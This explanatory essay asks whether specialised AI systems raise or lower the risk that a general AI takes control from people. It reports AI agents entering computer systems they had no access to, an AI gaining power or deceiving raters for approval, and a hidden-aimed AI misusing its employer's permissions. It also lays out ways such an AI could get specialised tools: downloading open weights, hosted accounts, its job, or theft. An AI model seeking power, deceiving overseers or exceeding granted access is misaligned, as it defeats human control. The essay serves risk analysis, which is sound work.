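# Does specialised AI raise or lower the risk from a general AI that outperforms humans?

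## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A specialised AI system does one kind of work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, playing chess, or searching software for security holes. Some of these systems do their work far better than any person. A general AI would be a single system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all cognitive tasks, and people worry about one that does them better than humans. Researchers disagree about whether specialised systems would help people withstand such an AI, make no difference, or leave people worse off because the general AI could use them too.

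The question can be put as a comparison between two worlds. In the first, laboratories have software that designs proteins better than any biochemist, and security firms have software that breaks into computers better than any human hacker. The second world has neither. The same general AI then appears in both, with the same abilities and with aims that conflict with what people want. In which world are people safer? In the first, people may have stockpiled treatments for diseases nobody has yet seen and closed the security holes in their banks and power grids. But the general AI could use the same software to design a toxin or break into a bank. In the second, people don't have these defences and the AI doesn't have this software, though an AI that outperforms biochemists and hackers might manage well enough without it.

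### Specialised and general, tool and agent

A specialised AI, or narrow AI in older usage, performs well only within one domain or kind of task. The definition doesn't limit how well it performs there. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems by breadth, from zero to five. A system at level 1, such as AlphaGo, has mastered one task. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, level 3 several domains that draw on different abilities, level 4 most domains of human thought, and level 5 all of them. A general AI that outperforms humans would be near the top of this scale, though the scale doesn't measure whether a system outperforms humans.

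Systems in the middle of the scale are hard to label. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose, though most people would call it specialised. The report's reason is that researchers can adapt models of this type to related tasks, such as predicting which proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind. Developers can also specialise a broadly trained model by refining it on radiology images or mathematics. In 2025, reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, specialised in this way, solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, which general models have since far surpassed.

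By 2026, general models do much of the work that once needed a purpose-built system, and "specialised" marks only a rough region of the scale from narrow to general. This blurred boundary matters to the dispute because a general AI that designs proteins well enough by itself doesn't need a separate protein designer. When a general AI does on its own what a specialised system does, this is called substitution.

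How broad a system is doesn't determine whether it acts. A tool gives an output when somebody asks for one and leaves the pursuit of goals to its user. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) places the difference in a program's last step. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays the calculation, including the best action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent executes the action. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

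*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes a tool from an agent by whether the user gives it an instruction ("send this email") or an outcome to achieve ("increase customer satisfaction"). The two tests mostly agree, but they give different answers for a program that sends one email on request. Although the program does execute something, the user still decides what the email is for, so it makes more sense to count it as a tool.

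These distinctions can combine in different ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy, from zero (the system can act only as a person dictates) to five (it performs every task without oversight). They score four real systems on both scales. The labels in the last column come from applying the definitions above to their scores.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
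| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | specialised agent |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 | specialised agent |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 | fairly general tool |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use | 3 | 3 | fairly general agent |

The car has the highest autonomy of the four but can do little except drive. The chat-only model can handle far more kinds of task but responds only when someone types. A protein-structure predictor is both specialised and a tool, since it returns a shape only when given a sequence. The two language models have the same score for generality. Claude is more autonomous because it can work through long sequences of actions, including operating a browser and calling other programs. A tool can therefore become an agent without becoming more general.

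Developers call the browser and the other programs the agent's "tools", and a specialised AI can be one of them. A protein-design AI returns a design to whoever sends the request, including a biochemist or a general AI. Much of the disagreement is about which of those two users benefits more from it.

### Three factors in the risk

The outcome at stake is loss of control, in which a general AI gains lasting power over people against their will. Bengio and colleagues define the term a little more widely, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Either way, somebody must first build a general AI, the AI must seek control, and the attempt must succeed. The risk is the product of three chances:

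Risk = P(somebody builds a general AI) × P(it seeks control, once it exists) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits a similar argument into six premises, which fit these factors fairly well. The first two concern building. They state that it becomes feasible to make the relevant systems and that people have strong incentives to do so. The next two concern seeking control. The third premise is that systems which would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems which would do so and still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some systems of the second kind, once deployed, do seek power and cause great damage. The fifth, that this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless, corresponds to success. The sixth, that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe,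 is a judgement about the result, so it is not a factor in the product.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole chain at about 5% by 2070, and raised the estimate to above 10% in May 2022. This estimate does not apply directly to general AI. Carlsmith's systems must be able to plan and to understand what they would gain from power over people, but they need to outperform the best humans only at some set of tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. A system could do that and still be far from general AI.

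Bengio and colleagues divide the problem differently, into capabilities that would allow an AI to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Propensity is the middle factor of the product. Capability affects the other two, since it determines whether a sufficiently able AI exists and how well it does once it tries. The environment mostly affects success. Specialised systems are part of that environment, which includes the outside programs an AI can reach and what it has permission to do with them.

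Specialised AI could move the first factor in either direction. A drug company with an AI that excels at designing molecules has less reason to pay for a general AI, and if enough customers are in that position, demand for general AI falls. But specialised systems that design chips or automate parts of AI research could bring a general AI sooner, and the profits from selling them could fund its development.

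Specialised AI most plainly lowers the second factor. Systems that inspect a model's internals or monitor its behaviour could help developers find bad aims before they release it. Bengio and colleagues mention research on predictors without agency, which could add a layer of oversight for agents people do not trust. Specialised AI could also raise the second factor, though less obviously. An AI that plans will presumably weigh its chances before it tries to take control, so anything that improves those chances also gives it more reason to try. The second factor therefore depends partly on the last one.

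The last factor is where most of the argument takes place, and four further terms help in following it:

- The capability gap is how far a general AI outperforms people at a task, counting each side with the tools it has. If people gain more from a specialised system than the AI does, the gap narrows.
- Availability is whether the general AI can in fact use a given specialised system, by permission, purchase, download or theft.
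- Interfacing cost is the time, effort and lost quality involved in getting a separate system to do what its user needs. A biochemist who spends a week preparing inputs for a protein designer pays a high one.
- A head start is the time during which people have specialised AI and no dangerous general AI yet exists.

Because the factors multiply, an argument about one of them cannot settle the question alone. As an invented example, if the chance that somebody builds a general AI is 50%, the chance that it has hostile aims is 40%, and the chance that it then succeeds is 50%, the risk is 10%. Specialised defences that cut the chance of success to 40% would lower the risk to 8%. But if the industry that produced those defences also raised the chance of somebody building a general AI to 62.5%, the risk would return to 10%. Both worlds described at the start include a general AI with hostile aims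 by assumption, so comparing them tests only the last factor. People could therefore be safer in the equipped world even if specialised AI does not lower the overall risk.

Specialised AI may lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it. "Unchanged" can mean that none of the factors changes, or that their changes cancel out, and these call for different evidence. The answer may also differ between systems. A program that designs vaccines and a program that breaks into computers are both specialised AI, and it would be a little surprising if they had the same effect.

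The harm that people do with specialised AI when no general AI is involved is a separate question from whether having specialised AI leaves people better placed against a general AI. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues for taking that harm seriously, because an expert with bad intentions could develop a novel bioweapon using only a model with powerful biological capabilities, and the same goes for cyberattacks at scale. That seems right, and anyone deciding whether the world should have more of these systems would have to consider it.

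### How the dispute arose

In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small organisation working on how to give a general AI goals compatible with human ones. One of his objections was that the Institute assumed a general AI would have to be an agent. He argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so a general AI probably could too. Such a tool, he said, would have no drive of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone, and it might help people work out how to build a safe agent. This tool proposal was about general AI. He discussed specialised AI under a different objection, suggesting that specialised systems might become powerful enough to vastly improve people's ability to prepare for a general one. He offered this as one possible scenario and did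 not say how it would work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied a month later. *Tool AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum that carried the exchange, reduces his reply to two points. Tool AI is about as difficult to specify and make safe as an agent, and few leading thinkers on general AI had proposed it. On the first point, Yudkowsky argued that showing users a plan does not make it safe if they cannot evaluate it. Suppose the system reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Nobody can check this by reading the sequence. If the programmers reward the system for plans that people rate highly, it may do best by giving them false information that leads to a result they like. If they reward it for leaving people with accurate beliefs, it may pick a plan whose consequences are easy to predict but terrible. Yudkowsky also denied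 that tools were the natural form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders without approval for each one, because human advice is often too slow or too costly to be worth having.

Both men were partly right. Developers now sell the same kind of model as a chatbot and as an agent, so the last step can be separated, much as Karnofsky described. But he treated the tool as the default, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe agents as increasingly common across industries.

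Both sides of the exchange were arguing about how to build a general AI, so they said little about specialised AI. Eric Drexler (2019) made it central in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that highly capable AI services would come before any general agent and could provide the security to constrain one, but he also warned that they could help people build a dangerous general agent.

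## The argument that specialised AI cannot lower the risk

An obvious objection to Drexler's hope for AI services is that a dangerous agent could use them too, which can be put as a dilemma. Suppose a specialised program finds security holes in software, and a general AI is trying to break into a power company. If the AI can already find holes as well as the program does, the program makes no difference, because the AI will do the work itself. If it can't, the program gives it a skill it lacked and so makes it more powerful. The program does not make people safer in either case.

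The dilemma looks as if it covers every possible AI. But both halves are about what the program does for the AI. The power company's engineers have the program too, and they may find the holes first. To conclude that people are no safer, the argument needs four premises:

1. The specialised system is available to the general AI.
2. The AI uses it at no higher interfacing cost than people do.
3. A wider capability gap means more risk.
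4. People gain nothing from the system that offsets what the AI gains.

Each of these premises has some support. Companies rent out many specialised systems to anyone who pays, and an AI that is good at breaking into computers might steal a copy of the rest. Programs exchange data with other programs very quickly, while an engineer has to type requests and read the answers. It also seems reasonable that an AI further ahead of people has a better chance of defeating them. The argument depends most on the premise about offsetting gains, which is also the hardest to defend. Where the AI already has the skill, it doesn't need the program, so it doesn't matter whether the AI can get the program or how easily it can use it. People are then no safer only if what they gain from the program does nothing to protect them.

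The four premises concern only the AI's chance of success, so even if they all hold, specialised AI could still lower the risk through one of the other two factors.

### Who holds which part of the argument

Daniel Kokotajlo (2022), in *Why agents are powerful*, thought that people with AI tools could not always stay ahead of AI agents, because the agents can use the tools too. He described an agent as a feedback loop that gathers knowledge, money and power and uses them to gather more. A person can do some of the work in this loop, but he expected that an AI would eventually do it faster and better. He compared the person to a passenger in a car, whose muscles add nothing useful to the engine.

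In a reply to a reader, Kokotajlo put the claim more carefully. He wrote that agents will use tools by default, because people will build agents with access to the latest ones, though an enforceable regulation might reserve the tools for people. The forecast has held up well so far, since developers now sell agents that operate browsers and call other programs. But it concerns who will be ahead once both sides have the tools, not by how much. An AI could still be ahead of well-equipped people, but by less than if nobody had any tools, and the dilemma holds only if this cannot happen. Kokotajlo also called his theory a beta version at best, based on analogies and intuitions rather than proof.

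Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which suggests that people with good tools might not fall far behind AI agents. Byrnes replied that if people with tools are powerful, AIs will eventually use tools too, and will also invent new ones. He expected AIs to start using tools sooner rather than later. Their ability to invent tools weakens the exception that Kokotajlo allowed, because keeping existing tools away from an AI doesn't help for long if it can make its own.

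Byrnes took most of Grace's points of this kind as reasons to think that an AI able to overpower humanity might arrive a bit later, not that it would never arrive. This claim is weaker than the dilemma's conclusion. A delay could help a lot if people used it to prepare, although Byrnes was not confident that a slow transition would be safer than a fast one.

In a Twitter reply to Grace's essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute) wrote that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter". A non-optimizer is a system that doesn't search for ways to bring about a goal, so the phrase covers most specialised tools. Soares was answering the part of the essay about whether advanced AI will pursue goals at all, and his point seems to have been that harmless narrow systems won't stop somebody from building a dangerous one. The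 line matches the "irrelevant" half of the dilemma only when it is read without that context. He gave no argument about what people could do with the narrow systems, and said he was too busy to offer more than a tweet.

Soares doesn't seem to think that specialised AI makes things worse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), he and Yudkowsky call for a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems like AlphaFold. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page in the book's online resources, argues that we cannot. It compares enhanced humans to horses rebuilt with the technology of 1908, which could not have competed with Ford's Model T. A mechanical horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car first. The page is about raising human intelligence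 and connecting brains to computers, which is different from giving people better programs, but the worry about timing also applies to specialised AI, because systems good enough to help might arrive only after the general AI does.

Kokotajlo and Byrnes support the premise about availability, and Soares thinks narrow systems won't matter. None of them shows that people gain too little from specialised AI to offset what the general AI gains from it.

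### A model of a tool that both sides use

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each party has a score for how well it performs some task without help. A specialised tool has a score of 100, but nobody gets the full 100 out of it, because interfacing costs use some of it up. Each party gets a share k of the tool's score, and it uses the tool only when that beats working alone:

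Performance = the larger of (own level) and (k × 100)

People's own level is 10 and their k is 0.6. The AI's own level is 20 and its k is 0.9, because it loses less in dealing with another program. Without the tool, people score 10 and the AI scores 20. With it, people score 60 and the AI scores 90. The tool looks bad for people if we measure the difference between the scores, which grows from 10 to 30 because the AI gains 70 points and people gain 50. It looks good for them if we measure the ratio, which falls from 2 to 1.5 because the tool multiplies people's score by 6 and the AI's by only 4.5.

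Each measure is the right one for some contests. Suppose the scores are the rates at which each side finds security holes, and both sides search the same software independently and at random. The AI's chance of finding any particular hole first is then its share of the combined rate, which is 20 out of 30 (about 67%) without the tool and 90 out of 150 (60%) with it. People can close any hole they find first, so the tool helps them.

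Now suppose the AI invents 20 new methods of attack a day and people can block 10. Without the tool, 10 get through. With it, the AI invents 90 a day and people block 60, so 30 get through. The scores are the same as before, but this time the tool leaves people worse off.

The model is very crude. It covers one task and assumes each party uses either its own skill or the tool, but not both. An engineer who rejects the tool's bad suggestions may do better than either would alone, and the same may be true of an AI.

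### Whether the ratio or the difference decides a contest

Economists have a literature on this question, because they study lawsuits, election campaigns and wars, in which each side spends resources to improve its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two formulas for that chance. Writing A for the AI's performance and H for people's, they are:

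Ratio form: P(AI wins) = A^m / (A^m + H^m)

Difference form: P(AI wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − H)))

The numbers m and s set how much an advantage counts. The table below uses m = 1, which gives the same result as the race to find security holes, and s = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's worked examples. His formulas take resources such as troops or money as inputs, so using them for skill at a task is questionable. The percentages show only the direction in which each formula's result changes.

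| Situation | People | AI | Difference | Ratio | AI's chance, ratio form | AI's chance, difference form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has the tool | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 67% | 60% |
| Both have it | 60 | 90 | 30 | 1.5 | 60% | 77% |
| Only the AI has it | 10 | 90 | 80 | 9 | 90% | 96% |
| Only people have it | 60 | 20 | −40 | 0.33 | 25% | 17% |
| AI has the skill, nobody has the tool | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 91% | 97% |
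| AI has the skill, both have the tool | 60 | 100 | 40 | 1.67 | 63% | 83% |

A tool that both sides can use lowers the AI's chance in the ratio form, from 67% to 60%, and raises it in the difference form, from 60% to 77%. Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits fights under nearly ideal conditions, on a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effect. He suggested the difference form for fights where there are places to hide, information is poor, and the winning side gets tired or distracted.

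A conflict with a general AI would almost certainly involve hiding and poor information, which is some reason, though not a strong one, to prefer the difference form and so to expect the tool to hurt people. An AI might never tire, and Hirshleifer was writing about conflicts between people. Even for those conflicts, Hwang reported no consensus about which form is analytically better or empirically more plausible.

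The answer also depends on the scale of the scores. Replacing each score with its logarithm turns the difference form into the ratio form, with s in the place of m. Chess ratings, unlike security holes per day, already work like logarithms in this respect, because a given difference in rating corresponds to given odds of winning. So if researchers test people and an AI on some benchmark and find that a tool widened the difference, they cannot conclude that the tool raised the risk unless they know how scores on that benchmark translate into winning.

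As m grows without limit, the ratio form approaches a rule under which the stronger side always wins, however small its lead. Hirshleifer notes that Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat work this way. Kokotajlo expects something close to this rule. He imagines a magical fire that burns slightly hotter than ordinary fire and throws its sparks slightly further. If it starts in one corner of a burning city, it ends up consuming more of the city than the ordinary fire does. He argues that small advantages in gathering resources likewise grow over time, and that the most powerful agent wins.

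If Kokotajlo is right, a contest of 10 against 20 ends the same way as one of 60 against 90, and the tool changes nothing unless it puts people ahead. His view therefore supports the claim that specialised AI is irrelevant much more than the claim that it is harmful. But he says the magical fire can fail if the city burns down before the magical fire has time to grow, or if ordinary fire has already used up the fuel around it.

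### When the AI already has the skill

If the AI's own level is instead 100, it can do by itself everything the tool does. It would score only 90 with the tool, so it doesn't use it. People still do, which raises their score from 10 to 60 while the AI's stays at 100. The difference falls from 90 to 40 and the ratio from 10 to about 1.7. The AI's chance of winning falls in both forms, from 91% to 63% in one and from 97% to 83% in the other.

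A tool that makes no difference to the AI can still affect the outcome, although this half of the dilemma treats the tool as irrelevant. If people improve while the AI does not, they are better off unless something else about the contest prevents it.

Resistance may take a fixed level of performance that people still fall short of, even with specialised AI. If stopping an engineered epidemic takes a score of 70, people who score 60 fail just as people who score 10 do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Someone who improves from beginner to master will still lose to it, though this would not hold if the player could consult Stockfish too. But a fixed requirement can also work in people's favour. If stopping the epidemic takes only 50, then 60 is enough, even if the AI scores 100.

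The AI might also win by a method that people's specialised tools don't cover. Suppose it could gain control either by designing a pathogen or by breaking into computers, and it scores 100 for skill at each while people score 10. A specialised AI that designs proteins raises people's score in biology to 60, so the general AI breaks into computers instead, where it still leads by 100 to 10. If the AI can choose its method freely, specialised tools may do little to lower the risk until people have them for every method that would work, or at least for the quick and reliable ones.

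A real AI would often have only partial skill at a task, a case the dilemma leaves out. In the model, the result depends on the AI's own skill level. With the other numbers unchanged, the shared tool widens both the difference and the ratio if that level is between 10 and 15. Between 15 and 40, the difference widens and the ratio narrows. Above 40, both narrow. The tool is therefore most dangerous when the AI without it is only slightly better than people at the task.

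An AI could be in that position at one task and far ahead at most others. Kokotajlo describes a mildly superhuman AI that can't process images or control a body, and needs a hundred times as much experience as a person to learn anything. Such an AI could use specialised systems to make up for its weaknesses. It could even benefit from a tool that doesn't help people. Suppose that people score 10 at planning, the AI scores 5, and a planning program scores 10. People score only 6 when they use the program, so they keep planning for themselves. The AI scores 9 with it and nearly catches up.

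### Where each premise fails

Availability fails if the AI can neither obtain the tool nor build one like it. People then lead by 60 to 20. If Byrnes is right that AIs will invent tools, that lead lasts only until the AI makes its own. Availability can also fail for people. A law might forbid companies to use a program that breaks into computers, or the program might be too expensive for them, while the AI steals a copy. The AI then leads by 90 to 10, which is far worse for people than if the tool did not exist. So restrictions on specialised AI help only if they limit the general AI's access at least as much as people's.

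Even if the premise about interfacing cost is true, it is too weak to support the argument, because it requires only that the AI use the tool at least as well as people do. If both have a k of 0.9, the premise holds, but both score 90 and the AI loses its lead. When both sides rely on the tool, the ratio of their scores depends only on their values of k. That ratio gets worse for people only if the AI's advantage in using the tool is greater than its advantage without one.

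With starting levels of 10 against 20 and the AI's k at 0.9, the tool hurts people on both measures if their k is below 0.45 and helps them on both if it is above 0.8. Between those values the measures disagree, as they did at 0.6. Better interfaces for engineers and biochemists could therefore make the same tool helpful instead of harmful.

A wider gap raises the risk only while the outcome is in doubt. In the difference form, an AI that leads by 90 points has a 97% chance of winning, so a further 100-point lead can add less than 3 percentage points to that chance. The premise that a wider gap means more risk also fails if people only need to reach a fixed level of performance, because then the AI's score doesn't matter.

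The remaining premise is that people gain nothing to offset what the AI gains. This fails most clearly if people have the tool during a head start. Engineers could then spend years closing security holes before any dangerous AI exists, and those holes would stay closed when the AI begins to search. The model leaves this out because it compares the two sides only after both have the tool. In the difference form, the shared tool raised the AI's chance from 60% to 77%. For people to be safer than if the tool had never existed, early work would have to bring that chance back below 60%, a cut of a little over a fifth.

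## Whether a general AI would need specialised systems and could get them

A specialised system can raise the risk by making the general AI more powerful only if the AI would benefit from the system and can get hold of it. How many systems meet both conditions is an empirical question.

A general AI would most need a specialised system for work it couldn't do at all, but it could also benefit from one for work it does well but slowly or at great expense. An accountant who can add up a column of figures still uses a spreadsheet. Similarly, an AI that could predict a protein's shape by itself might still call a specialised predictor and use the computing power it saves for something else.

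### The case for substitution and the case for specialists

The main reason to expect a general AI to substitute for specialised systems is that a model trained on many kinds of task can use what it learned from one in another. For example, one of the 42 simulated robot tasks in RoboDojo is to arrange number tiles to form the largest possible number. The movements are easy, and a language model has already learned from text which number is larger. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model OpenAI released in September 2026, did so well on tasks like this that it briefly had the highest average score, ahead of models built for robots.

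Astra did badly at precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, and the best specialised models did better. A couple more tasks like that might have put another model first. Astra's first place is therefore weak evidence that general models have overtaken specialised ones at controlling robots, but it shows that general knowledge can make up for a lot of clumsiness.

General models are also improving quickly at controlling robots. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the independent tester Robocurve found that the general model Claude Fable 5 succeeded at putting a block into a bowl 5% of the time, while Astra succeeded 95% of the time. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told the publication that one large model could plausibly handle both the reasoning and the movement. Many specialised robot models start out as general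 ones. Google made RT-2, an early example, by taking a language model that could interpret images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

The main argument that specialised systems will last is that they cost less to run and respond faster. A general model still contains its knowledge of law and chemistry while it moves a robot's arm, which makes it more expensive to run. The robot model π0 has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and takes 73 milliseconds to work out a full second of movement. Astra probably has trillions of parameters, and it pauses for seconds between movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, pointed out that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot, so a robot would still need a small model on board in case the internet connection failed.

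The designer of a specialised system can leave out everything the task doesn't require, which gives the system an advantage over a general one with the same computing power. Better general models probably won't remove that advantage, because designers can also use many of the advances behind them in small specialised models.

### Where specialised systems still lead

In chess, a specialised system's lead can be very large. Researchers at Princeton released a model called Queen in October 2026, in which a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero evaluates the board and a small language model turns the evaluation into a move with reasons. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2987 for the engine's network, 2697 for Queen and 514 for the language model without the network. The language model lost all 32 of the games it played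 alone.

A rating lead of 290 points means scoring about 84% in a match, so the engine's network would beat Queen comfortably. The language model would almost never take a point from either. But it has only 4 billion parameters, so we can't infer from this result how far the largest general models trail an engine.

Robot arms give a fairer comparison, because the general models tested were among the strongest of their time. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had general models move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time. Understanding Robots compares this with the 86% scored by MolmoAct, a specialised model, on the same benchmark. That was in July 2026, before Astra, and the gap has presumably narrowed since.

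The gap in speed may last longer. When Robocurve covered the bowl with a sheet of paper, the general model Claude Opus 5 worked out that it had to move the paper first, but took seven minutes on a task that a specialised model finished in seven seconds. Walking is harder still, because a robot that waits will fall over. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models managed one every few seconds, so the researchers had to pause the simulation between commands to test the models' skill.

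The most recent large test of humanoid robot control is *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. It gave nine general models ten household and industrial tasks in simulation. The winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. With partial credit it scored 71 out of 100, and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 57.5. All nine models could walk the robot through a warehouse without hitting the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put a total of five dishes in the rack.

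Artificial Analysis compared the general models only with each other, so its scores don't measure how far ahead specialised robot models are. But even the winner relied on a specialised program, a separate controller that kept the robot balanced throughout. In the earlier tests by Berman and colleagues, the models had to control the joints themselves or train a controller to do so, and none got the same type of humanoid up off the floor.

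Driving is one example of the difference in cost. In a parking-lot experiment, Astra steered a Toyota Corolla around a 134.7-metre course of cones. It succeeded on its second attempt, in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. Three other general models never finished. Srugim's Hebrew news report *נתנו למודלי AI שונים לנהוג ברכב אמיתי* puts the computing cost at about $92 a mile, roughly 500 times the petrol cost of an average car. One of the experiment's developers expects dedicated driving models to remain the practical choice for the foreseeable future, because they are faster and cheaper and have driven far more on real roads.

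Costs like these can fall quickly, though. Laurente-Ticong describes another Robocurve experiment, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. Better control software cut the average cost of an attempt from $164 to $13 and the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model. So part of the specialised systems' lead comes from how people have connected general models to robots.

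Winning at chess or loading a dishwasher wouldn't give an AI power over humanity, so these results are only weak evidence about the tasks that would matter in a conflict. They suggest that a general AI will often be able to do a specialised system's work before it can do that work cheaply or fast. How much this matters depends on the task. An AI that needs one good protein design can wait seven minutes for it, but an AI that has to screen a million designs would be much better off with a program that takes seven seconds for each.

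### A general AI that makes its own specialists

An AI without a suitable specialised system might also write one. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave ten general models an hour each to program a bot that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The models could run practice games, read summaries of them and revise their code. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were roughly level at the top, and together with GPT-6 Sol they were clearly better than the other seven. Such a bot is itself a specialised system, and it plays without further help from the model that wrote it, so it avoids the slowness that hindered Astra in the car.

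Berman and colleagues let general models train small neural networks to control simulated machines. Nearly all the models did worse this way than when they wrote a control program by hand. In an unfamiliar pinball game, only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a network that played well. To train a network, a model had to choose a goal for it, build a practice environment and wait a long time to find out whether either choice was wrong. The newest of these models came out in the first half of 2026, and a general AI that outperformed people at AI research would be unlikely to have the same trouble.

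Such an AI might still be short of data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out in laboratories. Those structures are public, so a general AI could train on them too. But drug companies keep some of their measurements of which molecules bind to which proteins private, and better programming can't replace that data. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe data as a key bottleneck for biological tools. They warn that a tool trained on new experimental results may have abilities that no other tool has. A general AI would probably need systems trained on such data for longer than it needed chess engines or robot controllers, since it would otherwise have to run the experiments itself or steal the results.

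### How a general AI could get a specialised system

The easiest way to get a specialised system is to download it. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with a suitable computer can run the model, pass it on and remove any safeguards the developer built in. Someone with enough computing power can also train an equivalent model from the code and training data alone. Carter and Butchello note that developers can't take back a fully open model, so some version of it is likely to stay available.

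Biology has the best surveys of how many powerful systems are open. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 biological AI tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the assessors put 13 of the 57 in a red group of high concern and 15 in an amber group that called for a closer look. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the most worrying tools are fully open source, which would be 8 of the 13. They also cite a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

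The figure of 8 in 13 may overstate how open dangerous tools are in general, because the assessors counted a tool's availability towards its score. A tool with dangerous abilities was more likely to end up in the red group if anyone could download it. Even so, those eight tools can be downloaded by anyone, so a general AI wouldn't need permission to get them.

Many other developers keep the model on their own computers and let users send it requests, sometimes for a fee. Google DeepMind gives anyone this kind of access to a version of AlphaFold 3, while researchers at universities and other non-commercial institutions can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers the large version of its protein model ESM3 only through its servers, but lets academics download a smaller one. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target.

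An AI needs an account and perhaps some money to use a hosted system, and neither is much of an obstacle. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* says that people can already connect AI agents to any digital tool, and that the same may soon be true of any robot. But a host can see what its users ask for and cut them off. If people discovered that a general AI was trying to seize control, they could close its accounts, though they couldn't reach any specialised systems it had already downloaded. A general AI would therefore have less access to hosted systems in an open conflict than in a hidden one.

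An AI could also get access to a specialised system through its job. Drug companies guard their data and the tools they build from it, so an outsider would find these hard to obtain. But a company that uses a general AI to design drugs has good reason to let it use them, and security against outsiders wouldn't stop an AI that has the company's permission. If the AI had bad aims that nobody had noticed, this would be the simplest way for it to reach private systems it couldn't build.

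The remaining way for a general AI to get specialised systems is to steal them. AI agents have already got into computer systems they had not been given access to, as the evaluation group METR documented in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A general AI better than any human hacker could presumably steal the weights of many restricted models. Most specialised models are also small enough to copy quickly and run on modest hardware, which makes them easier to steal than a large general model. Keeping some of them on computers with no outside connection would make them safer, but much less useful to the scientists who need them.

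### Keeping specialised systems from AI by rule

Kokotajlo conceded that an enforceable regulation might reserve tools for people. Carter and Butchello propose sorting biological tools into four levels of risk and using each tool's level to decide who may have access. Their rules could be a starting point for such a regulation, though they wrote them with human misuse in mind.

| Risk level | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
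| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate interest | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified users with a reason to use this tool | Identified users with a legitimate interest |
| 4, high | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users with a reason to use this tool |

A developer might confirm a legitimate interest by checking a user's email address and institution. For users who need a reason for access, Carter and Butchello suggest a video call or a government identity document, plus evidence, such as publications, that the user belongs to the scientific community. For the most restricted access, the developer would also check grant documents or talk to a colleague who knows about the project. Some of the experts they interviewed thought hosting a tool and doing basic checks on its users could help keep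 out language models and other bots.

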